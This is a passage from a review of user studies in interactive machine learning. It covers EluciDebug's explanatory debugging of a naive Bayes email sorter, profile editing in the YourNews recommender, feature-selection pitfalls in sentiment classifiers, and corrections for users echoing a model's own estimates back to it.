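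The unsound explanations also lost people's trust. The three lowest trust ratings all came from people with one-feature explanations. One of them could not understand why the sheet kept going back to loudness and never mentioned energy or anything else. They were right to be suspicious but could not tell what was wrong, and they rated their explanations as slightly more sound than complete when the opposite was true. So an explanation that is too simple can make people doubt even the parts that are correct. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) also found that nonsensical explanations can reduce trust, though the system's accuracy mattered more to people than whether it gave explanations.

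Despite their distrust, people with complete but unsound explanations gave the best ratings for benefits relative to effort, more than three times as high as those of people with less complete explanations. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that if users find full explanations too much work, designers should reduce soundness before completeness. This advice is risky for a system that takes corrections, because a user who believes that loudness alone decides which songs play will correct the loudness, and the other features will still cause the wrong songs to play.

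The 2013 experiment could not show whether that happens, because its participants only listened and answered questions. Participants with better mental models were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with the songs, and they could not use what they had learned to get better ones.

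## EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows its reasons and accepts corrections to them

EluciDebug, which Kulesza and colleagues presented in 2015, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders by topic. Users can see which words led to each decision and change how much those words count. Kulesza and colleagues call this approach explanatory debugging, because users correct the program's reasoning through the same explanations that reveal its mistakes. Teso and colleagues describe it as the first framework to make explicit use of explanations in interactive machine learning.

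Kulesza and colleagues give the example of Alice, an engineer who gets many kinds of email from her colleague Bob. She wants his messages about hockey to go to a sports folder and those about their project to a project folder. If she can only label messages, she moves one about hockey to the sports folder and hopes the classifier learns from the topic and not from the sender. Collecting enough examples may also take weeks, and by then the hockey season may be over. If she can edit the words the classifier uses, she adds "hockey" to the ones that indicate sports.

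### The principles of explanatory debugging

Three of the seven principles concern explanations, which should be sound, complete and not overwhelming. These goals conflict, since a full account of a complicated model is hard to take in. After their 2013 music study, Kulesza and colleagues had suggested giving up some soundness first. For EluciDebug they instead chose a classifier simple enough to explain almost in full, and initially limited it to the ten words that best separated the two topics. In their offline tests, raising the number of words to 50 did not improve the classifier.

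The conflict may also be milder if people can choose when to see more. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who opened a detailed explanation step by step took in much more of it than people given summaries, and reported similar mental effort. Showing all the detail at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than showing a summary.

The other four principles concern corrections:

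- Explanations should be actionable. In EluciDebug, the bars that show a word's importance are also the controls for changing it.
- Corrections should be reversible. Users can undo any number of word edits, because feedback can make a classifier worse, as it did in an earlier news recommender whose readers edited its features.
- The program should always honour feedback. People who used learning thermostats gave less feedback when the thermostat seemed to ignore them.
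- The program should show small changes. Arrows mark every rise or fall in its confidence, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted topic has just changed.

The evidence for the principle of soundness is weaker than Kulesza and colleagues suggest, because it comes partly from the AuPair experiment, in which participants with sounder mental models were no more satisfied than the others.

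### How an edit changes the classifier

EluciDebug uses a multinomial naive Bayes classifier, which judges a message by how often its words have occurred in the messages already filed under each topic. For a message d and a topic c, it calculates

Pr(c | d) = Pr(c) × Pr(d | c) / Pr(d)

Here Pr(c) is the share of labelled messages in the folder for topic c. Pr(d) is the same for both topics, so it does not affect which topic is more probable. Pr(d | c) is the product of the probabilities of the message's words in topic c, with each word counted as many times as it occurs. The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of each other.

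The probability of a single word w in topic c is

Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (sum of p over all words + sum of F over all words)

F is the number of times the word has occurred in messages on that topic. The smoothing term p is normally 1. Without it, a single word that had never occurred in hockey messages would make the probability of hockey zero, whatever else the message contained.

EluciDebug also uses the smoothing term, p, to apply users' corrections. When a user drags a word's bar upwards, the program raises p for that word and topic, as if the word had appeared there more often. Suppose the classifier uses four words and its training data contains a total of 16 word occurrences in each topic. The user then raises the hockey smoothing term for "canadian" from 1 to 6.

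| Word | Times seen in hockey | Times seen in baseball | Probability in baseball | Probability in hockey before the edit | Probability in hockey after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| canadian | 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| goal | 4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| player | 8 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| pitcher | 1 | 6 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The edit raises the probability of "canadian" in hockey from (1 + 3) / (4 + 16) = 0.20 to (6 + 3) / (9 + 16) = 0.36. The word is now 3.6 times as likely in hockey as in baseball, up from twice as likely.

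The edit also lowers the probability of every other word in the hockey topic, because the probabilities within a topic add up to 1. "Goal" falls from 0.25 to 0.20 and becomes weaker evidence for hockey. "Player", which was neutral, now counts slightly towards baseball. Before the edit, the words of a hockey message containing "goal" once and "player" four times favoured hockey by 2.5 to 1. They now favour baseball by about 1.2 to 1, so the user has sent the message to the baseball folder by strengthening a hockey word.

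A user who thinks each bar affects only one word would not expect this. EluciDebug at least marks the message in grey, so the user can notice the change and undo it.

Another problem is that an edit would have less effect as the user labelled more messages. If all the counts in the table grew tenfold and the smoothing terms stayed the same, the hockey probability of "canadian" would drop from 0.36 to 0.21. EluciDebug prevents this by increasing the smoothing terms in step with the counts.

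### Why folder size matters

The term Pr(c) makes the classifier favour the topic with more labelled messages. With 45 messages in the hockey folder and 5 in the baseball folder, the odds start at 9 to 1 for hockey. If the words in a new message favour baseball by 3.6 to 1, the odds are still 9 / 3.6 = 2.5 to 1 for hockey, and the classifier predicts hockey with about 71% confidence. If the folders were the same size, it would predict baseball from the same words with about 78% confidence.

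Users can easily skew the classifier without noticing, even when every label is correct. If someone files mostly hockey messages because they are easier to recognise, every later prediction shifts towards hockey. To avoid this, the user has to know that the classifier considers folder sizes as well as words. EluciDebug explains this beside each prediction, with a word cloud for the words, a bar chart for the folder sizes, and a line showing how the two combine.

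### Thirty minutes of sorting email

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The messages came from online discussion groups about hockey and baseball. Ten messages were labeled at the start, five for each topic, and 1,185 were not. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the classifier's predictions as accurate as possible. Forty people used the full program. The other 37 used a version without explanations that let them label messages but not make word edits. A short tutorial showed both groups how to use their version but not how it made predictions.

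The main measure was the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1. For the hockey folder, precision is the share of messages in the folder that belong there, and recall is the share of all hockey messages that end up in it.

| Average result | Explanations and word edits | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Mental model score, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
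| F1 of the classifier people worked with | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| F1 when retrained on labels alone, using all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |

On average, people with the full program added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 (including most of the ten that EluciDebug had chosen), and changed the importance of words 18.3 times. They did not report more effort than the other group, where one person wrote, "That was a long 30 minutes." They also rated their version as more helpful (4.8 out of 6, against 4.3).

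The gain per action exaggerates the advantage of the full program. Early corrections to a poor classifier usually help more than later ones, and the people who could only label took more actions (182, against about 108), so more of their actions came late. Comparing the groups after equal numbers of actions is fairer. Over the first 100 actions, people with the full program had classifiers at least as good as the others'.

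### What people understood

After the task, everyone took a test about a classifier that had learned from three short messages about swimming and tennis. They had to say which topic it would choose for each of 12 new messages, and why. The grader did not know who had used which version and scored only the reasons, since people could get the topics right by guessing.

Both groups did well on words with an obvious link to a topic. Most of the difference came from four questions about subtle words, which happened to occur in the training messages but had no natural connection to the topic. People who had used the full program scored 6.8 out of 8 on these, and the others scored 2.8. However, the first group also had a sheet of the classifier's important words during the test, so they could look up some answers. Their scores therefore partly reflect reading an explanation, which is easier than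 remembering how the classifier works.

Hardly anyone understood how folder size affected the predictions. On the four questions about it, people with the full program averaged 1.8 out of 8 and the others 0.6, and most people in both groups got none right. The bar chart beside each prediction either didn't explain the idea or went unnoticed. So the explanations gave people a fairly sound understanding of the classifier, except for folder size, which was one of its two parts.

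Kulesza and colleagues also found that people with higher mental model scores had better classifiers. The rank correlation was fairly weak (.282, p = .013) and was calculated across both groups combined. People with the full program scored higher on both measures, so the measures would be correlated even if understanding made no difference to anyone. Judging by the reported group differences, this alone would produce a correlation of about .3. The result is therefore not evidence that, among people using the same version, those who understood more trained better classifiers.

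### The labellers who did better

The ten-word limit kept EluciDebug's explanations short. This did not benefit the people who could only label, because they saw no explanations, and they could not add words to get around the limit. Text classifiers often use most or all of the words in their training messages, so Kulesza and colleagues later retrained everyone's classifiers with all the words. This reversed the result. People who had only labelled reached an average F1 of 0.94, against 0.87 for people who had used the full program.

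They had given about four times as many labels, which is probably why they did better. Labelling is quick, so they could do a lot of it in 30 minutes. This result is a clear counterexample to the strong claim that feedback is useful only when the user understands the learner. The group that knew less about the classifier, and almost nothing about folder size, gave the feedback that trained the best classifiers in the experiment.

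The retraining also ignored all the word edits, so the 0.87 comes from labels alone. It is still slightly higher than the 0.85 that the same people reached with their edits. Their edits, roughly 61 per person, apparently helped the classifier no more than letting it use every word did. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that mixing labels and edits may work best where labelling is easy, but they did not test edits on a classifier that used all the words.

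Some results do support the weak claim, that understanding makes feedback more useful. Even when only the labels counted, people with the full program did at least as well as the others after the same number of actions. They may have chosen more useful messages to label, perhaps because they could see how confident the classifier was about each one. Editing words also helps when there are few messages to label, as in Alice's case, because a user can add a word before any message containing it has arrived.

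The experiment cannot show whether understanding caused any of these benefits, because people with the full program had both explanations and an extra way to give feedback. The extra feedback could have helped without understanding, since someone who follows hockey can tell a classifier that "goalie" indicates hockey without knowing how it will use the word.

### Separating explanations from feedback

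Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, separated the effects of explanations and feedback, using a similar classifier and the same two sports. They ran two experiments with 180 online workers each. Everyone reviewed 20 messages with the classifier's predictions, and half the participants also saw its three most important words highlighted in each message. A third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the predicted topic, and a third named three useful words per message and the topic they indicated. The researchers randomly assigned people to the six combinations.

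In the first experiment, the classifier had learned from only 16 messages and was 76.5% accurate on a test set. The researchers applied each person's feedback after the session. Labels raised accuracy to an average of 83.6%, and suggested words raised it to 86.2%. Showing people the explanations changed these results by less than 0.2 percentage points. In the second experiment, the classifier started at 94.4%. Labels added 0.7 points and words added 1.4, and the explanations again made almost no difference.

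These results suggest that EluciDebug's advantage came mainly from the extra way of giving feedback. But the explanations here gave much less information than EluciDebug's. They highlighted three words and showed nothing about folder size or how the classifier would use a suggestion. The classifier also stayed the same throughout the session, so people could not learn from its responses. The researchers asked people how well they felt they understood the classifier but did not test their knowledge of it. With the weaker classifier, the explanations did not even increase this feeling of understanding. So the experiments show that these explanations did not improve feedback, but they do not show whether a better mental model would have.

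Some users in the experiments had wrong beliefs about the classifier. Of the 60 people who gave the weaker classifier no feedback, 53% thought it would now correctly sort a message it had previously got wrong. In the second experiment, one person who had been correcting labels wrote that simply telling the classifier it was wrong "may make it less accurate", but labels like theirs made it slightly more accurate on average.

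With the weaker classifier, the explanations also made people more frustrated and less trusting, because they showed that it relied on poorly chosen words. Being able to give feedback reduced the frustration. This supports Kulesza and colleagues' idea that people who can see a classifier's faults should be able to correct them, though the support comes from users' satisfaction and not from the classifier's accuracy.

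### Explanations in active learning

In active learning, users only supply labels, so an explanation can help only by improving those labels. Ghai, Liao and colleagues tested this with 36 online workers in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020). Their classifier used census details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Workers labeled the people whose predictions were least certain, and the classifier retrained after every label. Twelve workers saw only the census details, 12 also saw the classifier's prediction, and 12 saw the prediction with a bar chart of the features behind it.

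Over the course of 20 labels, the new classifiers gained 13.7 percentage points of accuracy with no predictions shown, 11.7 with predictions, and 11.8 with predictions and explanations. The differences among the three groups were not significant, but with 12 people in each group, only a large difference would have been.

Workers who had judged incomes well in a practice round gave better labels when they saw explanations with the predictions than when they saw the predictions alone. Workers who had judged badly gave worse labels with explanations and became more likely to accept wrong predictions. Ghai and colleagues had expected people who knew less about the task to benefit more. People can spot a bad reason in an explanation only if they know enough about the subject, and an explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive to everyone else.

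The bar chart also included a "base chance", which pulled predictions towards the lower income because most people in the data earned less than $80,000. It worked much like folder size in EluciDebug and caused similar trouble. One worker complained that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000" when the base chance had outweighed the other information. People seem to find it much less natural for a classifier to start with one answer favoured than to weigh the details of a case.

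Workers could also comment on the explanations, and mostly asked for changes in how much a feature counted, such as "Too much weight put into being married". People who saw only predictions wrote mainly about occupation, while those who saw explanations commented on a wider range of features. They also rated the reasons behind correct predictions higher than those behind incorrect ones. The explanations drew out richer feedback, but the classifier did not use it, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have helped.

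The workers' labels were often wrong, which weakens the objection from active learning that users need only answer each question correctly. Between 62% and 67% of their labels for a new classifier matched the census. For a classifier that had already learned from 200 correct answers, this fell to between 54% and 59%, and 20 more labels changed its accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. Cases that a trained classifier is uncertain about are often hard for people too. This difficulty could not arise in the car-price task, where every price had an obvious right answer.

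### Healthcare workers and a diabetes model

The participants in the tests so far were mostly amateurs. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) worked with nurses, paramedics, trainees and others who had experience caring for diabetes patients. In the main experiment, 70 of them had 15 minutes to improve a model that predicted diabetes from medical records. They could change its training data by dropping a variable, excluding patients whose values fell outside a chosen range, or having the program automatically correct problems such as outliers. The records contained many suspicious values, including large numbers of zeros.

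The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three kinds of explanation. One group saw explanations of the data, which showed each variable's distribution and possible errors. Another saw explanations of the model, which listed its main decision rules and most important variables. A third saw both kinds. All three groups had the same ways to change the data, so this comparison avoids the confound in the EluciDebug experiment.

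People with both kinds of explanation ended with significantly more accurate models than the other two groups, and 16 of those 18 people improved on the original model. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that 59.25% of the 25 people with data explanations improved it, as did 40% of the 27 with model explanations. Neither percentage gives a whole number of people. Both would if the researchers had swapped the percentages or the group sizes, since 16 is 59.25% of 27 and 10 is 40% of 25. The ranking of those two groups is therefore doubtful, and their final accuracies did not differ significantly.

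This looks like good evidence that fuller explanations lead to better feedback, but the groups did not differ in how well they understood the system, either on a test modelled on EluciDebug's (p = .67) or in their own opinion (p = .85). If the test was sensitive enough, the extra explanations helped in some way other than improving people's mental models. They may have given people ideas for things to try. For example, a nurse who sees that many patients have a blood pressure of zero can exclude those patients without knowing how the model learns.

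The procedure made trial and error easy. The program showed the model's accuracy on its test data after every change, and participants could make as many changes as time allowed, then return to the most accurate version. Choosing the best of several attempts on the same test data tends to overstate how well a model will do with new patients. In a separate set of 30 interviews, one participant who had seen only the explanations of the model said after an improvement, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher."

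The group with both kinds of explanation may also have ended up with more persistent people. Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 92 participants and excluded 22 who did not finish the tasks or answer every question. The group with both kinds reported the heaviest workload and was the smallest at the end, so it lost the most people if the groups started out about equal in size. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

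### Correcting the location of a face

In two more recent experiments, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, asked whether the order of a model's mistakes affects the quality of people's corrections. Someone who sees good explanations early might trust the model too much and overlook later errors. The 713 participants saw blurred photographs with a box where a classifier had supposedly found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

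In the first experiment, each person saw 40 photographs, and the box was correct in 60% of them. For some people the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, for others it fell from 80% to 40%, and for the rest it stayed at 60%. In the second experiment, the change came between two sessions, and participants believed the classifier had learned in the meantime. People's corrections were generally accurate, and the order had only small and inconsistent effects on their accuracy.

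The experiments had no real classifier, so they cannot show whether the corrections would have improved one. They do show that people can correct a stated reason accurately while holding a false belief about what produced it. The right place for the box depends only on where the face is, whereas the right setting for a word's bar in EluciDebug depends on not only that word but also the other words, the size of the folders, and the rule that turns the user's edit into new probabilities.

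## A news recommender and a sentiment classifier whose users edited the features

EluciDebug, the email sorter, started with a classifier limited to ten words, and most of its users' edits added words it lacked. YourNews, a news recommender, usually had a fuller record of its users' interests before they changed anything. In *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007) found that people got worse recommendations when they could edit the words behind them than when they could not, although the researchers had expected editing to improve the recommendations.

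### How YourNews used its profiles

YourNews collected articles from 62 news feeds and sorted them into eight topics, such as national news and health. For each topic, it built a profile from the 100 most heavily weighted words in the articles the user had opened. It weighted words by tf-idf, as the music recommender AuPair did. It then scored each new article by its cosine similarity to the profile. This measure treats the profile and the article as lists of word weights, and runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions):

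similarity = (sum of profile weight × article weight over all words) / (length of profile × length of article)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The recommender placed articles with higher scores nearer the top of the recommended list and gave them more stars, with a penalty for older news.

Users saw their profile beside the articles, with the most important words in the largest type. They could remove a word with a click, restore it with another, or type in a new one, and the recommendations changed at once.

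Removing a word from a profile can make the recommendations worse. Suppose a profile gives "school" a weight of 3, and "police" and "shooting" 2 each. An article about a school security law has weights of 3 for "school" and 2 for "security", and an article about police pay has 3 for "police" and 2 for "pay". The first scores 0.61 and the second 0.40. If the user removes "school" because it seems too general, the first article drops to 0 and the second rises to 0.59. The article about police pay now ranks first, even for a reader who wants news about safety in schools.

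### More edits, worse recommendations

Ten graduate students acted as information analysts and collected passages for two reports, one on a series of school shootings and one on outbreaks of food contamination. Each student used the editable version for one topic and a version with the same recommender but a hidden profile for the other. They had two 15-minute sessions on each topic, with newer articles added in the second.

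In the second session, more than 90% of the top recommendations were relevant when the profile was hidden, compared with an average of about 71% across the students when they could edit it. In the students' reports, 75% of the items they selected were relevant with editable profiles, compared with 87% with hidden ones. The reports also covered fewer of the main events with editable profiles, 60% against 75% for food contamination and 71% against 78% for the shootings.

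Ahn and colleagues report a p-value that rounds to zero for the difference in recommendations. A study of ten people could hardly produce a value that low unless the calculation counted many lists from the same person as separate results. The difference is large, but less certain than the p-value implies.

The students who edited most tended to get the worst recommendations:

| Topic | Words added | Words removed | Relevant articles in the top 20 |
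|---|---|---|---|
| School shootings | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| School shootings | 0 | 0 | 94% |
| School shootings | 2 | 1 | 90% |
| School shootings | 3 | 4 | 84% |
| School shootings | 1 | 15 | 30% |
| Food contamination | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| Food contamination | 6 | 0 | 67% |
| Food contamination | 4 | 5 | 61% |
| Food contamination | 6 | 0 | 61% |
| Food contamination | 1 | 4 | 52% |

The number of edits accounts for 94% of the variation among the five people who worked on the shootings, but only 16% among the five who worked on food contamination. The fit improved when Ahn and colleagues counted each removal as four additions, which they take as some evidence that removals did more harm. This is at most a hint, because they chose the number four to best fit these ten people.

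Poor recommendations could also have led to more edits, since someone with a good list has little reason to change it. The student who removed 15 words already had a poor list at the start of the second session, though some of the removals may have come before that. Ahn and colleagues suggest another explanation. Many top articles repeated news the students had already read, and some students may have removed words to push those stories down. Doing so would have lowered their scores, because the measure counted relevant articles whether or not they were new. However, the students' reports also covered fewer of the main events, which suggests that some of the harm was real.

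The students did not seem to notice. They rated their experience with the editable version 3.9 out of 5, against 3.4 for the other version, but the difference was not significant. They were equally confident in both versions. In interviews, many said they had expected their edits to have a greater effect. Their rating of how useful it was to add words fell from 4.1 in the first session to 2.9 in the second.

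Ahn and colleagues had hoped that people would learn from their mistakes because the list changed right after each edit. They suspect people did not learn because they could not tell good recommendations from bad ones. If so, being able to restore a removed word helped little, since users have to notice the damage before they can undo it.

### Profiles that benefit from editing

Annika Waern had found a similar pattern in a 2004 study of news filtering. As Ahn and colleagues summarise it, users improved incomplete or bad profiles but typically harmed good ones. Even random edits could produce this pattern, because a good profile has more ways to get worse than to get better.

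In an earlier experiment, reported in *Can readers understand their profiles?*, Rudström and Waern (2001) found that news filtering worked better when it started from a profile the user had written, even after the system had learned from further feedback. Filtering did not improve when users modified a profile the system had already learned. Users' ratings of the profiles also did not match how well the profiles filtered news, which supports the suspicion about the YourNews students. These users knew useful things about their own interests, but they could not judge what a trained profile still lacked.

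*NewsMe* (2007) provides weaker evidence against editing. Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky had 20 students manage lists of articles to follow or avoid. The recommendations did not differ significantly in quality from those of a version that learned only from what people read. Few students edited their lists. In the second of three stages, the two who made the most changes had the lowest precision for their topics. In the third stage, the heaviest editor on one topic again had the lowest precision, at 4.4%, but two people who had changed nothing were nearly as low, at 4.9% and 6.0%, so something other than editing must have caused their poor results.

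Control over words can also help. Ahn and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Koenemann and Belkin in which people searched 15% better when they could see and choose the words that a search engine added to their queries. In a later study, di Sciascio and Brusilovsky found that a search tool gave better results than a simpler one when people actively used all its controls. But the newer tool also drew on information about other users, and people chose how much to use the controls, so the controls may not explain all of the improvement.

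### Emotional words and invented scores

The YourNews study was too small to show how people decide what to edit. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) studied those decisions more closely in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*. They suspected that rapid updates encourage people to fix whatever problem they see at the moment without considering the whole model. Their experiments used sentiment classifiers, which label texts such as film reviews as positive or negative.

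In the first experiment, 100 online workers judged whether each of 56 words would help a machine classify film reviews. For each word, they saw ten review snippets and two scores, for the classifier with and without the word. There was no real classifier. Wu and colleagues invented the scores to pair both emotional and neutral words with good and bad results. For example, workers saw "amazing" lower the score from 94 to 52 and "life" raise it from 58 to 96.

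Wu and colleagues then fitted an equation to the workers' choices:

log-odds of "relevant" = −1.301 + 1.061 × S + 3.464 × P − 0.621 × S × P

S is the rescaled difference between the two scores, and P is the strength of the word's emotional tone, which the researchers took from a dictionary. The weight on tone is about three times the weight on the score. If both measures have a maximum of 1, a neutral word with the best possible score has a 44% chance of being judged relevant, while a strongly emotional word with the worst possible score has an 85% chance.

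The workers' choices were understandable, since the instructions warned them that the scores were estimates and could be wrong. Anyone who kept "amazing" was probably right about film reviews. Workers noticed the conflicts, since they took longer to decide when the tone and the score disagreed. But the experiment could not show whether their choices would have improved a classifier.

### Fifty-six words and a real classifier

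The second experiment used a real classifier and 25 people from a university who had taken machine learning courses or built models. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. For each person, it learned from 400 film reviews, using about 6,460 words and short phrases as features. The scores that people saw came from a separate development set of 100 reviews. Wu and colleagues held out another 2,500 reviews for testing.

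Participants went through the 56 features that best separated positive from negative reviews in the training data. For each feature, the program trained the classifier with and without it and showed both F1 scores on the development set. If the participant judged the feature irrelevant, the program removed it and went on with the smaller set.

| Average F1 score | Before the edits | After the edits |
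|---|---|---|
| Development set, which supplied the scores people saw | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Held-out test set | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The classifier seemed to improve by four points, but it was about one point worse on new reviews. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, because the edits suited peculiarities of the 100 development reviews. The drop on new reviews was not statistically significant (p = .230), so the experiment shows that the participants wasted their effort, but not that they made the classifier worse.

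There is some doubt about the size of that p-value. Wu and colleagues report that individual changes averaged −0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.019. With 25 people, an ordinary t-test on those figures would give a p-value of about .008. Their own test uses ranks and can give a different answer, but their confidence interval for the average change includes zero, and an interval calculated from these figures normally would not. One of the reported numbers may be wrong, so real damage remains possible.

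The experiment supports Teso and colleagues' warning about wasted effort much better than their warning about worse models.

On average, the participants removed 28 of the 56 features that appeared to be the classifier's best. The classifier barely changed because more than 6,400 other features remained, and many overlapped with the removed ones. For example, a classifier that loses "waste" may still have "waste of" and "waste of time".

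The task also gave people little chance to help. They could only remove features, all of which had already been identified as useful from the training data. The result is therefore a poor guide to what people can do when they can supply something new, as EluciDebug's users could by adding their own words.

### How small gains add up to nothing

The scores gave participants very little reliable information. If a classifier is right about 77% of the time, its measured accuracy will vary by about four percentage points between random sets of 100 reviews. The two scores for a feature typically differed by four or five points. One feature out of thousands is unlikely to matter that much, so much of the difference was probably noise, including randomness in training the random forest.

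Repeatedly choosing the better of two noisy scores produces an apparent improvement. Suppose removing a useless word changes the predictions for two of the 100 reviews, and each change is equally likely to be right or wrong. The score then has a one-in-four chance of rising by two points and the same chance of falling by two, and otherwise it stays the same. Someone who keeps only the removals that raise the score gains, on average, half a point per word tried, or four points after eight words, although the classifier is no better at judging new reviews.

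The development score rose even though the participants did not follow the scores this closely. Based on the reported averages, their decisions agreed with the scores for about 30 of the 56 features, while random choices at the same rate would have agreed for about 28. They weighted emotional tone and scores in almost the same proportions as the online workers had, but rated the scores as less important (2.0 out of 5, against the workers' 3.2).

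Editing is also difficult because features overlap. If two phrases carry the same information, removing one may change nothing until the other is removed too. The effect of an edit therefore depends on earlier edits and on thousands of features the participant never saw. Test scores rose and fell during editing, even for participants who ended with a better classifier. Wu and colleagues found nothing in the participants' choices that predicted who would improve the model.

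### The simulated users

Wu and colleagues simulated users to test more situations than they could with people. Each simulated user kept making changes until 1,000 in a row failed to meet its standard. Some judged features by emotional tone, some by the development score, and some by the mixture the 25 participants had used. They deleted features, replaced single words with longer phrases, or fixed one misclassified text at a time.

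The simulations covered three kinds of text, three amounts of data, three learning algorithms and four strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. With 100 runs of every combination, this came to 97,200 runs. On average, none of the three ways of judging features and none of the three ways of changing them had a significant effect on test performance. Some of the other conditions did:

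| Condition | Average effect on test F1 |
|---|---|
| 500 texts for training and development | Rise (p < .001) |
| 1,000 texts | No significant change (p = .359) |
| 5,000 texts | Fall (p < .001) |
| Film reviews | Small rise (p = .044) |
| Posts on Twitter | Fall (p = .004) |
| Emails, sorted into spam and not spam | Fall (p = .002) |
| Logistic regression | Fall (p < .01) |
| Random forest | No significant change (p = .784) |
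| Support vector machine | No significant change (p = .165) |
| Strongest regularisation | Rise (p < .001), but to a poor final score |

The amount of data is the most informative of these. Simulated edits helped when the classifier had few examples and hurt when it had many. Similarly, people in Waern's study improved poor profiles and harmed good ones. Edits also helped in a pilot with only five training texts, but the classifiers were still close to guessing. Wu and colleagues conclude that labelling more examples may be a better use of people's time than selecting features. In the EluciDebug study, the label-only group's classifiers did best once they could use every word, which supports this conclusion.

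The simulated users knew much less than people do. Their only knowledge of language was a dictionary of emotional tone, which lists "Oscar" as neutral even though it is usually praise in a film review. Emotional tone is also hardly relevant to identifying spam. The simulations are good evidence that following noisy scores does not help, but they probably underestimate what a knowledgeable person could contribute.

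### What the participants misunderstood

The 25 participants had some training in machine learning, so they had presumably heard of overfitting. Their failure could still have come from a wrong mental model of the learner, the data or the measurements.

A random forest can largely ignore an uninformative word, because its trees split on the features that best separate the examples. Someone who misunderstands the learner might think that such a word does harm until a person removes it. A participant who kept in mind how the forest works would have removed very little and saved about 17 minutes of work.

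Someone who misunderstood the measurements would trust a small change in the scores on 100 reviews. The participants' low opinion of the scores suggests that many of them did not make this mistake, or at least not fully. But when they discounted the scores, they had only their own sense of which words mattered, which could mislead them if they misunderstood the data. For example, a neutral word can be good evidence if it occurs mainly in one kind of review.

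This third explanation seems the most likely for most of the removals, but Wu and colleagues did not test anyone's mental model. They suggest that people's understanding may have been incomplete because the program showed only scores and snippets, and that fuller explanations might have led to different choices. They also did not compare people who understood the classifier well with people who did not, since the online workers never trained a real one. The experiment therefore does not test the weak claim, that understanding the learner makes feedback more useful, but it shows that general training in machine learning is not enough to make this kind of feedback useful.

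### A learner with a model of its user

If the users cannot easily correct for overfitting, the learner might be able to do it for them. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) took this approach in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*. They were concerned that a person who sees what a model has learned will repeat some of it back. If the model treats that feedback as new evidence, it counts the same data twice.

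Suppose a model has learned from its data that a word has an 80% chance of being relevant, or odds of 4 to 1. A user sees this estimate, takes it into account, and answers 90%, or 9 to 1. A naive learner treats the answer as independent evidence and multiplies the odds, giving 36 to 1, or about 97%. But if the user combined the displayed estimate with their own knowledge by the rules of probability, that knowledge contributed a factor of 9/4 = 2.25. Multiplying the original 4 to 1 by this factor gives 9 to 1, the user's answer. If the user had repeated 80%, the factor would be 1 and the model would not change.

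Daee and colleagues tested this correction on a model that predicted star ratings from reviews of kitchen products. The model had 824 possible keywords but only 500 reviews to learn from. They recruited 48 students and researchers and analysed the answers of 45, who used sliders to rate how likely each of 70 keywords was to be relevant. The sliders started at zero for 23 people and at the model's estimates for the other 22.

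| How the model used the feedback | Average squared error on 4,649 new reviews |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.835 |
| Feedback from people who did not see the model's estimates | 1.749 |
| Feedback from people who saw the estimates, uncorrected | 1.744 |
| The same feedback, corrected | 1.705 |

The estimates seemed to influence people. The model gave "recommend" only a 16% chance of being relevant. People who saw this figure rated the word at 74% on average, compared with 84% among those who did not. The correction improved the predictions for all 22 people who saw the estimates.

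The correction also helped ten participants who said they had not paid much attention to the estimates, though on average it helped them less than the others. They may have been more influenced than they realised, or the correction may also work for some reason other than removing borrowed information. Applying the same correction to the group who never saw the estimates would have helped decide between these possibilities, but Daee and colleagues did not report doing so. They also assumed that people combine evidence rationally and collected only one round of feedback.

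The uncorrected feedback is just as important for the argument, because it reduced the error on new data by about 5% in both groups, even though these people did not know how the model would use their answers. Correcting for double counting raised the gain to about 7% without teaching them anything.

Several differences could explain why this feedback worked when feedback from Wu and colleagues' participants did not. People gave a probability for each keyword, and the model weighed it against the data, so a mistaken answer did not remove the keyword. They also had no score to try to improve, and the model had fewer reviews to learn from than keywords, so outside knowledge could help more.

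### Learners that tolerate poor advice

In *End-User Feature Labeling*, Das, Moore and colleagues (2013) gave the same people's advice to several algorithms, which makes their study an even better test of how much depends on the learner. Their 43 participants had no background in machine learning. Each had 12 minutes to read 24 messages from online discussion groups about computers, things for sale, medicine and space, and to highlight any text that would help a machine recognise the topic. They could mark single words, phrases, punctuation or combinations of separate words, and made about 32 suggestions each.

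Das and colleagues compared these suggestions with an ideal set that a program chose by analysing all the messages. Some of the suggestions were excellent. Ten participants chose "sale", one of the best features in the ideal set. But the best single word for medicine was "writes", perhaps because members of that group often quoted each other, and no participant chose it. Participants preferred words related to a topic's meaning, and on average their suggestions were less than half as informative as the ideal ones.

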